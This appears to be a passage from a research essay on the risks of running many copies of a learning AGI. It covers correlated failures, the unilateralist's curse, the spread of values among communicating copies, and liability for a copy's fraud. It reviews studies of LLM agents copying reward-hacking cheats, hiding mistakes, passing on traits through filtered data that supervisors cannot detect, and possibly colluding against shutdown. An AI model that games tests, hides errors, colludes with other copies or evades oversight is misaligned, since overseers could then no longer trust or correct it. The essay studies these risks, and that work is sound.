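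| Method | Common drift | Spread | Job knowledge kept | What needs retesting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to the original | Small if terms are short | Small if terms are short | Almost none | The original, when the work changes |
| Reset to a trained state for each job | Limited mainly to what arose in training | Differences from training remain | What the copy knew when the owner saved it | Each trained state |
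| Central learner | Possible, and reaches every copy | None just after recopying | Lessons from all jobs, but perhaps not local details | Each new central version |
| Teaching in words | Possible through shared notes | Remains | Each copy's own, plus whatever others can explain | Every copy and the shared notes |
| Veto for an earlier version | Continues, though the veto may stop some harmful decisions | Continues | All of it | Every copy and the veto itself |

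## Are copies that differ more dangerous than copies that are all alike?

Resets and central learning keep copies alike, but that doesn't necessarily make them safer. A varied group is more likely to contain at least one dangerous copy, while identical copies could all become dangerous at the same time.

Suppose each of 1,000 copies has a 0.1% chance of turning dangerous within a year. If the copies turn dangerous independently, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If they are identical in every way that matters, the chance is 0.1%, but if one turns dangerous, all 1,000 do. The expected number of dangerous copies is one in either case.

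Real copies would probably fall in between, because they share an upbringing and a reward function but have different jobs. A beta-binomial model can represent this. Each group has a random failure rate, averaging 0.1% across groups, and the copies in a group fail independently at that rate. If the correlation between any two copies' failures is 0.01, about two thirds of groups have a rate below 0.01%, and about one in 40 has a rate above 1%.

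| Correlation between copies' failures | Chance of at least one dangerous copy | Average number, if there are any | Chance of 10 or more | Chance of 500 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 63% | 1.6 | 0.00001% | Almost zero |
| 0.01 | 21% | 4.7 | 2.8% | Almost zero |
| 0.1 | 4% | 24 | 1.8% | 0.0004% |
| 1 (identical) | 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

If one dangerous copy is enough to cause a disaster, independent copies are the riskiest, but if it takes 500, identical copies are. If it takes ten, slightly correlated copies are riskier than either, because ten independent copies almost never become dangerous at the same time and identical copies rarely become dangerous at all.

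The correlation alone doesn't determine these chances, so an owner would also need to know what makes copies fail together. Suppose a hidden fault has a 1 in 100,000 chance of making all 1,000 copies fail, and each copy otherwise fails independently at a rate of just under 0.1%. The correlation between two copies is again about 0.01, but the chance of at least one dangerous copy is now 63% instead of 21%. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves more generally that correlations between pairs can't determine how often every member of a group fails at once.

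### When one copy is enough

A copy could cause a disaster even if it meant well. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers groups in which any member can take a step that affects everyone. In one example, scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most think publishing the discovery is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference.

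In their model, every agent wants what is best for everyone but estimates an action's value with random error, and it acts if its estimate is above zero. If *p* is the chance that one agent wrongly approves a harmful action, the chance that at least one of *N* agents does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ, the same formula as for dangerous copies. When the action's true value is one standard deviation of the error below zero, a single agent wrongly approves it 16% of the time, and at least one of four agents does so about half the time. At three standard deviations below zero, a single agent approves it about once in 740 cases, but at least one of 1,000 agents does so 74% of the time.

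Identical copies with the same information would all approve the action or all reject it, so adding more of them wouldn't raise the chance of a mistake. Varied copies could reduce the risk with remedies from Bostrom and colleagues, such as sharing their evidence, holding a vote or requiring a higher estimate of the action's value before acting alone. In one version of the model, each of two agents should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and each of four only if its estimate is above 1. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest agent decide, would remove the group's bias towards acting.

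A developer could teach the original AGI such a rule before copying it. Copies might be able to identify one another and vote more easily than people can, but a copy whose values had changed might ignore the result.

Conformity also has drawbacks. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not support their principle, because much progress began with people who defied their contemporaries. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret US history of the Vietnam War. But they also suggest that people may remember successful defiance better than failed defiance, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action too much for other reasons. *The Unilateralist's “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses their concession about history to argue against them. Among 1,000 varied copies, the one that acts alone might be reporting a fraud that the others have learned to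 tolerate.

If a copy did turn hostile, the other 999 might be able to stop it. In a transcript published by The Hub, the AI researcher Yann LeCun similarly argues that people have always had countermeasures against bad actors, and that good people will have powerful AI too. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin argues that if the strongest AI could turn the world's forests and fields into factories and solar farms by 2030, the second-strongest could equip buildings with sensors, lamps and filters by then.

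In *Munk AI debate confusions and possible cruxes* (2023), Byrnes replies to LeCun that good AIs can't stop bad ones if nobody knows how to build good ones. He thinks LeCun's design would produce AIs that pursued their own interests with callous disregard for people. This objection is about common-mode failure, a shared fault that can make many copies fail together. If the shared reward function had such a fault, there might be no trustworthy copies to defend people.

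Even 999 trustworthy copies might not be enough to stop one dangerous copy. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that a defender has to secure many weak points, while an attacker needs to succeed only once. If the defenders stopped 99% of attempts and the dangerous copy made 100 independent ones, at least one would succeed 63% of the time. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Seth Herd argues that it is easier to set off explosions than to stop them, and notes that Byrnes has reached similar conclusions by somewhat different reasoning.

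Nobody has measured the balance between attack and defence for AGIs, and it would probably depend on a copy's job. A copy in a shipping office would start with no more computing power than any other copy. It would have to gain much more before it could do serious harm, which would give the others a chance to notice. A copy that ran a virus laboratory might be able to do serious harm in one afternoon.

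### How variety could protect

Farmers who grow a single crop variety risk losing the whole harvest to one disease. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan studied a similar risk among organisations that rely on the same algorithm, in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). According to a summary in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), firms that use the same algorithm to choose whom to hire can end up worse off.

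Applicants can lose too, because if every firm uses the same algorithm, one mistake can shut a person out of every job. Kim and colleagues simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 firms each ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews, but if they all used the same ranking, 75% would get none. When each firm chose an LLM at random, about 20% got none. Different models helped a lot, but much less than independent decisions would have.

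Other theorists are less worried. Some argue that firms would still hire about as many people, and that applicants with several offers would have more choice. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it models. But overall welfare is a total or an average, so it can stay high even if every employer wrongly rejects the same person.

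Variety might also make it harder for copies to conspire. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AIs with roughly human abilities could become dangerous by outnumbering people and working together. Identical copies would have the same aims and could predict one another's choices, whereas copies with different aims would have to bargain, and any of them might report the plan. If a plot needed 50 copies to keep quiet and each had an independent 5% chance of reporting it, there would be a 92% chance that at least one did. The unilateralist's curse would help people here, since one member can also spoil a joint project.

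That argument is plausible, but nobody has tested it on copies of an AGI. Copies that disagreed about most things might still cooperate to avoid being shut down.

Varied copies are also better at catching one another's mistakes. Suppose that two copies must approve every risky action, so a dangerous action goes ahead only if both are dangerous. If each is dangerous with probability *p* and the correlation between them is *ρ*, the chance that both are is:

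*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

When *p* is 0.1%, the chance that both copies fail is one in a million if they are independent, 11 in a million if their failures have a correlation of 0.01, and 1,000 in a million if they are identical. A second identical copy therefore adds no protection. Even the slight correlation makes a joint failure 11 times as likely as it is for independent copies, but a joint failure is still about 90 times less likely than the failure of a single copy.

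### How independent are separately made systems?

Engineers have long hoped that separately made systems would fail independently. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and the computer uses the output that most of the programs agree on. If the programs failed independently, the majority would rarely be wrong.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs, each of which had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. After each program had passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran all 27 on the same million random cases. Of these, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time.

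But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened in about 127 cases, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). In two cases, eight programs failed at once. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, a subtle mistake that gave wrong answers in borderline cases because the computer's arithmetic had limited precision. Knight and Leveson found no sign that the specification had caused the shared faults. They suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people get them wrong in the same way.

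They cautioned that their programs were short and that the result might not apply to other problems. The result showed only that N-version programming might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless.

AI programmers show the same pattern. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by coding agents that used models from several companies. At least two programs failed together in 429 cases, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many had used the wrong kind of circle in one of the geometry problems.

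Voting still reduced the average number of failures per million cases, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Most of the benefit came from outvoting unusually bad programs, the worst of which had failed 10,469 times. The worst groups of three failed 419 times because at least two of their members shared the same fault. If copies of an AGI behaved like these programs, a vote would protect an owner from one odd copy but not from a misconception that many copies had inherited.

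Tests can't easily establish that very rare failures are independent. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues that experiments can't justify assuming independence for software that has to be extremely reliable. To show with 95% confidence that both AGI copies in a pair turn dangerous less than once in a million careers, testers would need to observe about three million pairs without a joint failure.

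LLMs from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues examined the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% that random choices would produce. More accurate models agreed more often, even after allowing for shared developers and similar sizes. On forecasting questions, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

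Voting works less well when models make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that 15 models voting together got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the others often outvoted it.

Models can all fail together more often than pairwise correlations suggest. Chen found that all 67 models tested failed on the same 5.2% of mathematics problems, about two and a half times the rate a standard statistical model predicted from those correlations. This estimate rests on only 17 problems, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. A varied group of models still did better than several answers from one model of similar quality.

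Choosing a checker from another developer may not help much either. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) used simple classifiers to read from open models' internal activity whether they judged claims to be true, then compared pairs of models. Errors had a correlation of 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. But both models accepted the same false claim almost as often in pairs from different families (8.9% of the time) as in pairs from the same family (9.8%). With another type of classifier, pairs from different families did slightly worse than pairs from the same family.

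The formula for two copies explains this. If each model wrongly accepts 20% of false claims, both would accept 4% of them even if their errors were independent. Reducing the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the share that both accept only from 9.8% to 8.2%. Choosing a checker that is more different but less accurate can therefore let more false claims through.

An owner can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. For example, a copy might accept both that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. One of these must be wrong, so if a second copy also accepts both, the two share an error. This test will miss an error that a copy makes consistently, and Gorbett and colleagues note that a system trained to be consistent will rarely contradict itself.

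All these experiments measured mistakes in answers or programs rather than dangerous behaviour, so their correlations can't be used directly in the calculation for the AGI. But they do make it unsafe to assume that its copies would fail independently. The mistakes were correlated even though different people wrote the programs and many of the models came from different developers. Copies of the AGI would have more in common, since they would all start with the same weights.

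### When does each view hold?

Let *s* be the chance that one dangerous copy acting alone causes a disaster, and *S* the chance that 1,000 acting together do. A group of 1,000 independent copies has one dangerous copy on average, so its risk is roughly *s* when *s* is small. Identical copies have a 0.001 chance of all being dangerous, so their risk is 0.001 × *S*. They are therefore riskier only if *S* is more than 1,000 times *s*.

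| Chance that one copy alone causes a disaster | Risk with independent copies | Risk with identical copies, if 1,000 together always succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| One in a million | 0.0001% | 0.1% |

If a single copy could release a virus, the weakest-link view is right, and variety increases the danger. Variety is safer when a disaster, such as the seizure of a country's banks or army, would need hundreds of copies. An owner can influence which case applies by limiting what each copy can do alone and requiring approval from a second copy with a different history. The owner then needs enough variety for the second copy to notice problems, but not so much that the second copy often blocks good decisions.

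This comparison assumes that every copy has the same 0.1% chance of turning dangerous, however much it learns. An owner of identical copies could do all the testing on one saved state, which might reduce that chance. Separate learning could raise it, as it did when agents learned from notes on harmless tasks, or lower it, as audits did for copy B.

Copies that learn separately can also share faults inherited from the original, which the comparison leaves out. Suppose there is a 0.05% chance that the original passes a dangerous fault to every copy, and each copy has another 0.05% chance of developing one at work. Compared with identical copies, the chance that all 1,000 are dangerous falls from 0.1% to 0.05%, but the chance that at least one is dangerous rises from 0.1% to 39%. Variety that comes only from different jobs therefore gives little protection against a bad upbringing or a flawed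 reward function, unless the jobs happen to correct the fault.

AGIs with different upbringings and reward functions would be a better hedge, although the evidence from LLMs suggests that they too could share many mistakes. They would also cost much more, because the owner would have to pay for several upbringings instead of one. The figures for independent copies hold only if one copy's failure doesn't make another's more likely, which may not be true if the copies communicate.

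## How do values spread among copies that communicate?

Copies that work together would also learn from one another by reading each other's notes, building on each other's work and perhaps imitating whichever copies seemed to be doing well. Social scientists call it cultural transmission when beliefs, habits or values pass from one individual to another. This makes the copies' failures less independent, because one copy can pick up another's bad habit.

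### A simple model of contact

Suppose 1,000 copies start with the same value for some disposition. At each step, every copy moves a fraction *m* of the way towards the group average *M*, and its own experience then adds a random change with a variance of *s*:

new *xᵢ* = *xᵢ* + *m*(*M* − *xᵢ*) + random change

Contact shrinks each copy's distance from the average by a factor of 1 − *m*, and experience then adds to it. If the spread (the variance around the average) is *V*, the next step turns it into (1 − *m*)²*V* + *s*. It stops growing when

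*V* = *s* / (1 − (1 − *m*)²)

This comes to about 5.3*s* if *m* is 0.1 and about 50*s* if *m* is 0.01. Without contact, the spread keeps growing by *s* at every step. The table gives all amounts in multiples of *s*.

| Steps | Spread, no contact | Spread, *m* = 0.01 | Spread, *m* = 0.1 | Average's expected squared distance from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 4.6 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 100 | 44 | 5.3 | 0.1 |
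| 1,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 5.3 | 1 |

The last column is the same with or without contact, because the copies' moves towards the average cancel out. The average therefore keeps wandering, though slowly here because 1,000 independent changes mostly offset one another. Real copies would share some influences, such as a flawed reward function or a news story they all read. If a tenth of the variance came from shared influences, the average's squared distance from the start would be about 101*s* after 1,000 steps. With *m* at 0.1, the spread would still be less than 5*s*. An owner who only compared the copies with one another would see close agreement and miss how far they had all moved.

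When copies communicate, the majority's experience can also outweigh a copy's own. In the example of the hidden mistakes, hiding one earns an average reward of +0.6 in A's office and −0.6 in B's. Suppose three quarters of the copies work in offices like A's and the rest in offices like B's. Every copy hides one mistake per step, and the value it places on hiding mistakes then moves a tenth of the way towards its reward and a fraction *m* of the way towards the group average. The group average settles at +0.3. Copies in offices like B's settle at −0.6 without contact, at −0.15 if *m* is 0.1, and at about +0.08 if *m* is 0.3. With *m* at 0.3, they lean towards hiding mistakes even though auditors find most of the ones they hide.

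### Imitating the successful or the majority

Copies might imitate some copies more than others. Suppose 1% of them hide mistakes, and in each round every copy picks another to imitate. If copies that hide mistakes have better ratings, which make them twice as likely to be picked, the odds that a copy hides mistakes double every round. The habit would spread to 56% of the copies after seven rounds and 91% after ten.

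Copying the majority would have the opposite effect on a rare habit. If each copy looks at three others at random and does what at least two of them do, a habit found in a fraction *p* of copies will be found in 3*p*² − 2*p*³ of them after one round. A habit found in 1% of copies falls to 0.03% after one round, but one found in 60% reaches 99.8% after six. Conformity would therefore protect the group from one odd copy but make it harder to correct a fault that most copies already had.

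### Agreement nearby, differences far away

People often listen most to those who already resemble them. In *The Dissemination of Culture*, Axelrod (1997) modelled this tendency to explain why groups stay different even though influence makes individuals more alike. *Model 10*, an online tutorial, rebuilds his model with 100 agents on a 10-by-10 grid. Each agent has five features, such as language or dress, and each feature starts with a random value from 0 to 9.

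At every step, the computer picks an agent and one of its neighbours. The chance that they interact equals the share of features on which they agree, so two agents that match on two of the five features interact 40% of the time, and two that match on none never interact. If the pair interacts, the agent copies one of the neighbour's features that differs from its own.

Agents can end up with different cultures even though no rule makes them less alike. In the tutorial's run of 100,000 steps, 97 agents ended with the culture 02696, and three in a corner ended with 86932. These cultures don't match on any feature, so the border between them was permanent.

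The number of cultures that survive depends on the model's settings. *Aligning Simulation Models* (Axtell, Axelrod and colleagues, 1996) reproduced the results in a second, independently built model. More separate regions remained when each feature had more possible values. Fewer remained when there were more features, because neighbours were then more likely to have something in common. As the grid grew, the number of regions first rose and then fell.

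Axelrod's agents change only by imitation, but copies of an AGI would also change through their own experience. Klemm, Eguíluz and colleagues added random changes to the model in *Global culture*. Rare changes destroyed diversity because they occasionally gave two isolated neighbours a feature in common, which let them imitate each other again. Frequent changes created new differences faster than imitation could remove them. The model switched between these outcomes at roughly one random change per *N* ln *N* steps, where *N* is the number of agents and each step gives one agent a chance to imitate a neighbour. For 1,000 agents, that is about one change per 6,900 steps. Copies that learned continually would probably change far more often than that, so on this model they would stay varied, with groups that kept forming and dissolving.

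Large groups also tend to stay diverse in later versions of the model. In *Non-equilibrium phase transition and cultural drift in the continuous-trait Axelrod model*, Campos, Reia and Fontanari (2025) found that large populations with imperfect copying stayed fragmented and never settled. In *Local Convergence and Global Diversity*, Flache and Macy (2008) argued that diversity survives better when several neighbours influence an agent at once.

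Copies of an AGI would start out identical instead of random, and their shared upbringing would probably always leave them with something in common. Borders of Axelrod's kind therefore seem unlikely unless the owner creates them by restricting who can communicate. For example, the owner might let copies exchange notes only within their own profession, so hospital copies would hear only from other hospital copies. The copies in each profession would then stay close to their own average, but nothing would stop the averages of different professions from moving apart.

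### How language models settle on a convention

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested whether LLM agents would reach agreement without a leader. In the main experiment, 24 agents ran on the same model. The researchers repeatedly paired two at random and had each choose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its last five rounds and wasn't told it belonged to a group.

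The whole group still settled on one letter, by about the fifteenth round for three of the four models. Groups of 200 took about as many rounds per agent.

Agents settled on some letters more often than chance would explain, even when single agents had no clear preference. In a version with only the letters Q and M, agents built on Llama 3.1 chose M first 50.8% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from half. By their third turn they chose it 56.3% of the time, because their reaction to failure depended on which letter they had tried first. An agent that failed to match with M and then with Q went back to M in 85% of cases, but one that failed with Q and then with M went back to Q in only 45%. Testing one agent with no history couldn't reveal this bias, and testing one AGI copy might similarly miss what 1,000 copies would come to agree on.

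The researchers then added agents that always used the other letter. In laboratory experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25% can overturn a convention. Among the LLMs, the share needed ranged from 2% (one agent in a group of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. A few copies that refused to change could therefore change a whole group's behaviour, though an arbitrary letter is much easier to give up than a value that affects an agent's rewards. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) also warns that shared behaviour isn't necessarily a shared norm, because a norm requires agents to expect certain behaviour from one another.

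### One cheat in a shared record

Copying a teammate's cheat is closer to learning a bad value. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 LLM agents. Vaid gave the agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. He told them to report any problem they couldn't solve and not to write code just to satisfy the tests. Agents that cheated made their programs return the wrong answer needed to pass the faulty test.

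Most of the agents ran on one model, gpt-5.6-luna, so they had the same weights and differed only in what they had seen, much like copies on their first day. The table shows results for that model from several experiments.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 7% |
| Teammates' honest work only | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat that the system had accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
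| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

The rejected cheat still spread, perhaps because it showed agents a method that worked. The same cheat spread much more when the record marked it as accepted, and agents often gave the acceptance as their reason for copying it. Vaid notes that such written reasoning can leave out the real cause, so the experiments that changed only the label are stronger evidence that the label had an effect.

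Agents also cheated without an example to copy. In teams whose shared record was still empty, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions saying that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests. When agents working alone read that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated.

To test how far cheating could spread from one agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. None of the code was labelled. Among the remaining agents, the share that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others.

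It is less clear how long the habit would last. Vaid gave some agents a second problem in the same conversation, this time with nothing in the record. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem. A copy of a brain-like AGI would store what it learned in its weights, which these agents did not, so the result from a single conversation may be the better guide to what it would do.

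Whether copies follow bad examples also depends on the original model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Other models from the same maker may not be as resistant, since a study that Vaid cites found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied such cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. An owner could test the original AGI's resistance to bad examples before copying it, but the copies might lose that resistance as they learn.

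### Messages that change along a chain

Influence can also pass from one copy to the next, as in the children's game of telephone. In a preliminary experiment, *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models* (2024) passed a story through 50 agents, each of which retold the version it received. The story stayed the same for several retellings, then changed in a burst and settled again. An owner who compared two consecutive versions from a stable period could wrongly conclude that the whole chain had passed the story on unchanged.

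*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) uses similar chains to look for attractors. If a model slightly favours a certain kind of text each time it retells a story, the small changes add up, and very different stories can end up sharing a property. Copies of one AGI would start with the same preferences, so a lesson might change in the same direction at every handover. An instruction such as "log every error unless the supervisor says otherwise" could gradually lose either the rule or the exception.

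*Mind Viruses* (2026) studies ideas and goals that lead an agent to persuade others to adopt them. Agents that adopted these ideas also wrote them into files, so the ideas survived after the agents' working memory was cleared. The ideas did not spread to agents that had been explicitly warned about self-propagating ideas.

### Traits hidden in ordinary data

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that a supervisor who reads messages like these and deletes the bad ones might not stop values from spreading. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They remove anything that isn't a number and train a "student" model on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes chooses cats. Cloud's group called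 this subliminal learning and found that the student usually had to start from the same model as the teacher.

A shared start matters because of how the weights relate to the outputs. Suppose the teacher differs from the shared starting weights by a small change Δ, and let *J* be the matrix that describes how small changes in the weights affect the outputs. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *J*Δ. If the student takes a small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move in the direction *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The part of this movement that points along Δ is proportional to

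Δᵀ*J*ᵀ*J*Δ = |*J*Δ|²

which can't be negative. So when the student imitates the teacher's numbers, it also moves towards the teacher's weights, and some of the teacher's other traits can come along. This holds whatever the outputs are about. But it assumes that one *J* describes both models, which is true only while their weights are close together.

Copies of an AGI are therefore unusually likely to pick up each other's values at first, because they start with the same weights. If one copy trained on another's shipping forecasts, it might acquire some of that copy's attitude to hiding mistakes, even though no human could detect that attitude by reading the forecasts.

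The effect should weaken as the copies diverge. *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (Chauhan and Shah, 2026) tested this with small networks that recognise handwritten digits. The student saw only random noise and learned to match three of the teacher's outputs that had nothing to do with digits. It still recognised about half of all digits, compared with 10% for guessing. The researchers then made the teacher learn faster, which moved its weights further from the starting weights the two networks shared. The student's accuracy fell to 10%, even though the teacher still got about 95% right.

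The results for language models are less tidy. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained students on numbers generated by teachers that had a favourite animal. They counted how often a student came to prefer that animal more than every comparison student whose teacher had no such preference. For those successful runs, the last column gives the median increase in the probability that the student gave to the animal.

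| What the two small Pythia models shared | Successful runs | Median gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same trained model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights, but not the order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

The second row resembles copies that separated at birth. Copies of a mature AGI would at first resemble the first row, then resemble it less as they learned. But sharing starting weights made no such difference in another family of models, and the advantage of using the same model wasn't consistent when students learned from the teacher's full probabilities instead of the numbers it generated. So divergence would probably weaken subliminal learning among copies but might not end it. Transfer could also be much stronger from copy A to copy B than from B to A.

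If copies do influence each other less as they diverge, subliminal learning would work somewhat like Axelrod's rule. Copies that often trained on each other's work would stay similar and so remain easy to influence, while a copy that had drifted away would become harder to bring back.

Repeated copying weakens a trait but may not remove it. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave a model a preference for owls and trained a fresh copy of the base model on numbers the first model generated. They continued this for ten generations, training each new copy on the previous model's numbers. The first model mentioned owls in every answer, the second in 55.6% and the last in 21.1%. After the first step, the rate fell by only about 10% per generation. These figures may be higher than usual, because the researchers chose two of their three chains partly for how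 much usable data the first model produced. When they removed the standard instructions that came before each question, the last models never mentioned owls, but the researchers could still detect a trace of the preference in the models' internal activity.

*Imprinting* (2026) studied a trait closer to a moral value than a favourite animal is, using one teacher that avoided harm and one that accepted it. Students trained on the teachers' answers to ordinary tasks came to differ in how much harm they avoided. The two teachers would have chosen different words at only about 2% of positions in the answers. Leaving those positions out of the training narrowed the gap between the students, but a clear difference remained.

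There is also evidence that the effect is fragile. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, a student named wolves in 8.9% of answers before training. After training, it named them in 50.4% of answers when given the same standard instructions as in training, and in 12.9% when the instructions were missing. The effect disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of a small adapter. Tang and colleagues did find it after training all the weights of a small model, so it is still unclear when the effect survives full training. This matters because a brain-like AGI probably wouldn't limit its learning to an adapter.

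An LLM's preferences and its predictions of text come from the same weights, trained in much the same way. In Byrnes's account, predicting another copy's words would update a brain-like AGI's world model, while its desires would change through reward. This separation might also make the AGI less vulnerable to subliminal learning, though nobody has tested that. It wouldn't prevent ordinary imitation if the AGI had a drive to win the approval of other copies.

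### Agents that talk in public

Moltbook, a public forum that opened in late January 2026, works like Reddit, except that AI agents write the posts and comments while people mostly watch. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang et al., 2026) followed 148,000 agents there for a month. The agents responded strongly to social rewards, adopted the norms of particular communities and enforced those norms on others.

Researchers disagree about whether the result is healthy. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) found that posts with risky instructions were more likely than other posts to draw replies that enforced norms. *Form Without Function* (2026) reports that this analysis covered 39,026 posts, that about 18% of them urged other agents to do something, and that toxic replies were rare. It also reports that Riegler and Gautam analyzed 19,802 posts and found widespread hostility to people, coordinated bot networks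 and attempts to manipulate other agents. They rated the site's risk "critical."

These studies are weak evidence about copies. The agents had different owners and instructions, and a reply that enforces a norm doesn't show that anyone's later behaviour changed. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) raises the question of whether the agents are socialising or only producing text that looks like it, and *Let There Be Claws* (2026) recommends caution about the data because the site was new and grew fast. A better study would follow agents that started from one saved state and measure what they did elsewhere after joining different communities.

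### Do good norms spread as readily as bad ones?

In Vaid's networks, values spread less readily by example alone. One planted cheater was enough to start the spread of cheating, and 64 silent honest agents couldn't stop it. In a separate experiment, agents that saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test cheated 14% of the time, while agents with an empty record never cheated. They apparently learned from the honest examples that honesty didn't work.

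Honest agents had more influence when they spoke up. When they posted warnings about the faulty test, 12% of agents in the networks were cheating after three rounds, compared with 30% when they didn't. In groups of six teammates with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 did after one warning and 2 did after two. A message from the cheater in favour of cheating had no effect. Warnings worked much less well once the system had approved the cheat, with 82% of agents still cheating after a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

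Other researchers have tried to spread good behaviour deliberately. *You Only Align Once* (2026) uses a few "seed" agents to encourage cooperation in a group. Its review of earlier work reports that harmful behaviour spread from agent to agent, but that cooperation was often fragile and depended on which model was used.

The difference may depend more on which values are rewarded than on which are good or bad. In Vaid's experiments, cheating passed the test and honest work failed it, so an agent that copied whatever succeeded would cheat too. If copies that hid mistakes had worse ratings and were half as likely to be imitated, the odds in the earlier example would halve each round, and honesty would spread as fast as hiding mistakes did before. Ashery and colleagues' stubborn minorities could likewise promote a good convention or a bad one.

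Vaid recommends that a system accept work only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings reach the team before then. Both measures depend on someone noticing the fault in time. In copy A's office, where 80% of hidden mistakes go undetected, the other copies would mostly see that copy A's supervisor is satisfied.

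## Who answers for what a changed copy does?

Suppose a freight broker in Vienna buys copy 417 in January 2027 and puts it in charge of billing. The copy's manager praises high profits and never checks its invoices against the warehouse's records. In September, after eight months of learning, the copy bills a furniture importer €200,000 for storage that never took place. Nobody told it to do this, and it had passed every test before the sale.

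The importer can probably get its money back from the broker, because a company can't normally keep payment for a service it never provided, no matter who or what wrote the invoice. It is harder to say whether anyone deserves blame, or who should bear the loss if the broker is bankrupt.

Several parties contributed to copy 417's fraud. The developer wrote the reward function and chose to sell a system that keeps learning. The broker gave the copy its job and didn't check its work. Others may have influenced it, such as clients who paid inflated bills without complaint or another copy whose notes recommended padding bills. The copy's own learned values also made the fraud attractive to it.

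Investigators could use saved states to separate some of these causes. They could start 100 duplicates under each condition in this table and give every duplicate the same chance to invent a charge. The results in the table are hypothetical.

| What investigators run | Duplicates that invent a charge |
|---|---|
| The original, from its saved state | 1 in 100 |
| Copy 417, as it was in September | 70 in 100 |
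| The original after eight simulated months at this broker | 60 in 100 |
| The original after eight simulated months at a broker that checks invoices | 3 in 100 |

These results would count against both companies. The broker could have removed most of the risk by checking invoices, and the developer sold a system that usually turned to fraud under a careless manager. But nobody could use the figures to divide the blame, because each cause seems to account for nearly the whole effect. Almost none of the duplicates would have cheated without the learning, or if the broker had checked invoices. Blame also depends on what each company should have known.

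### Is there a responsibility gap?

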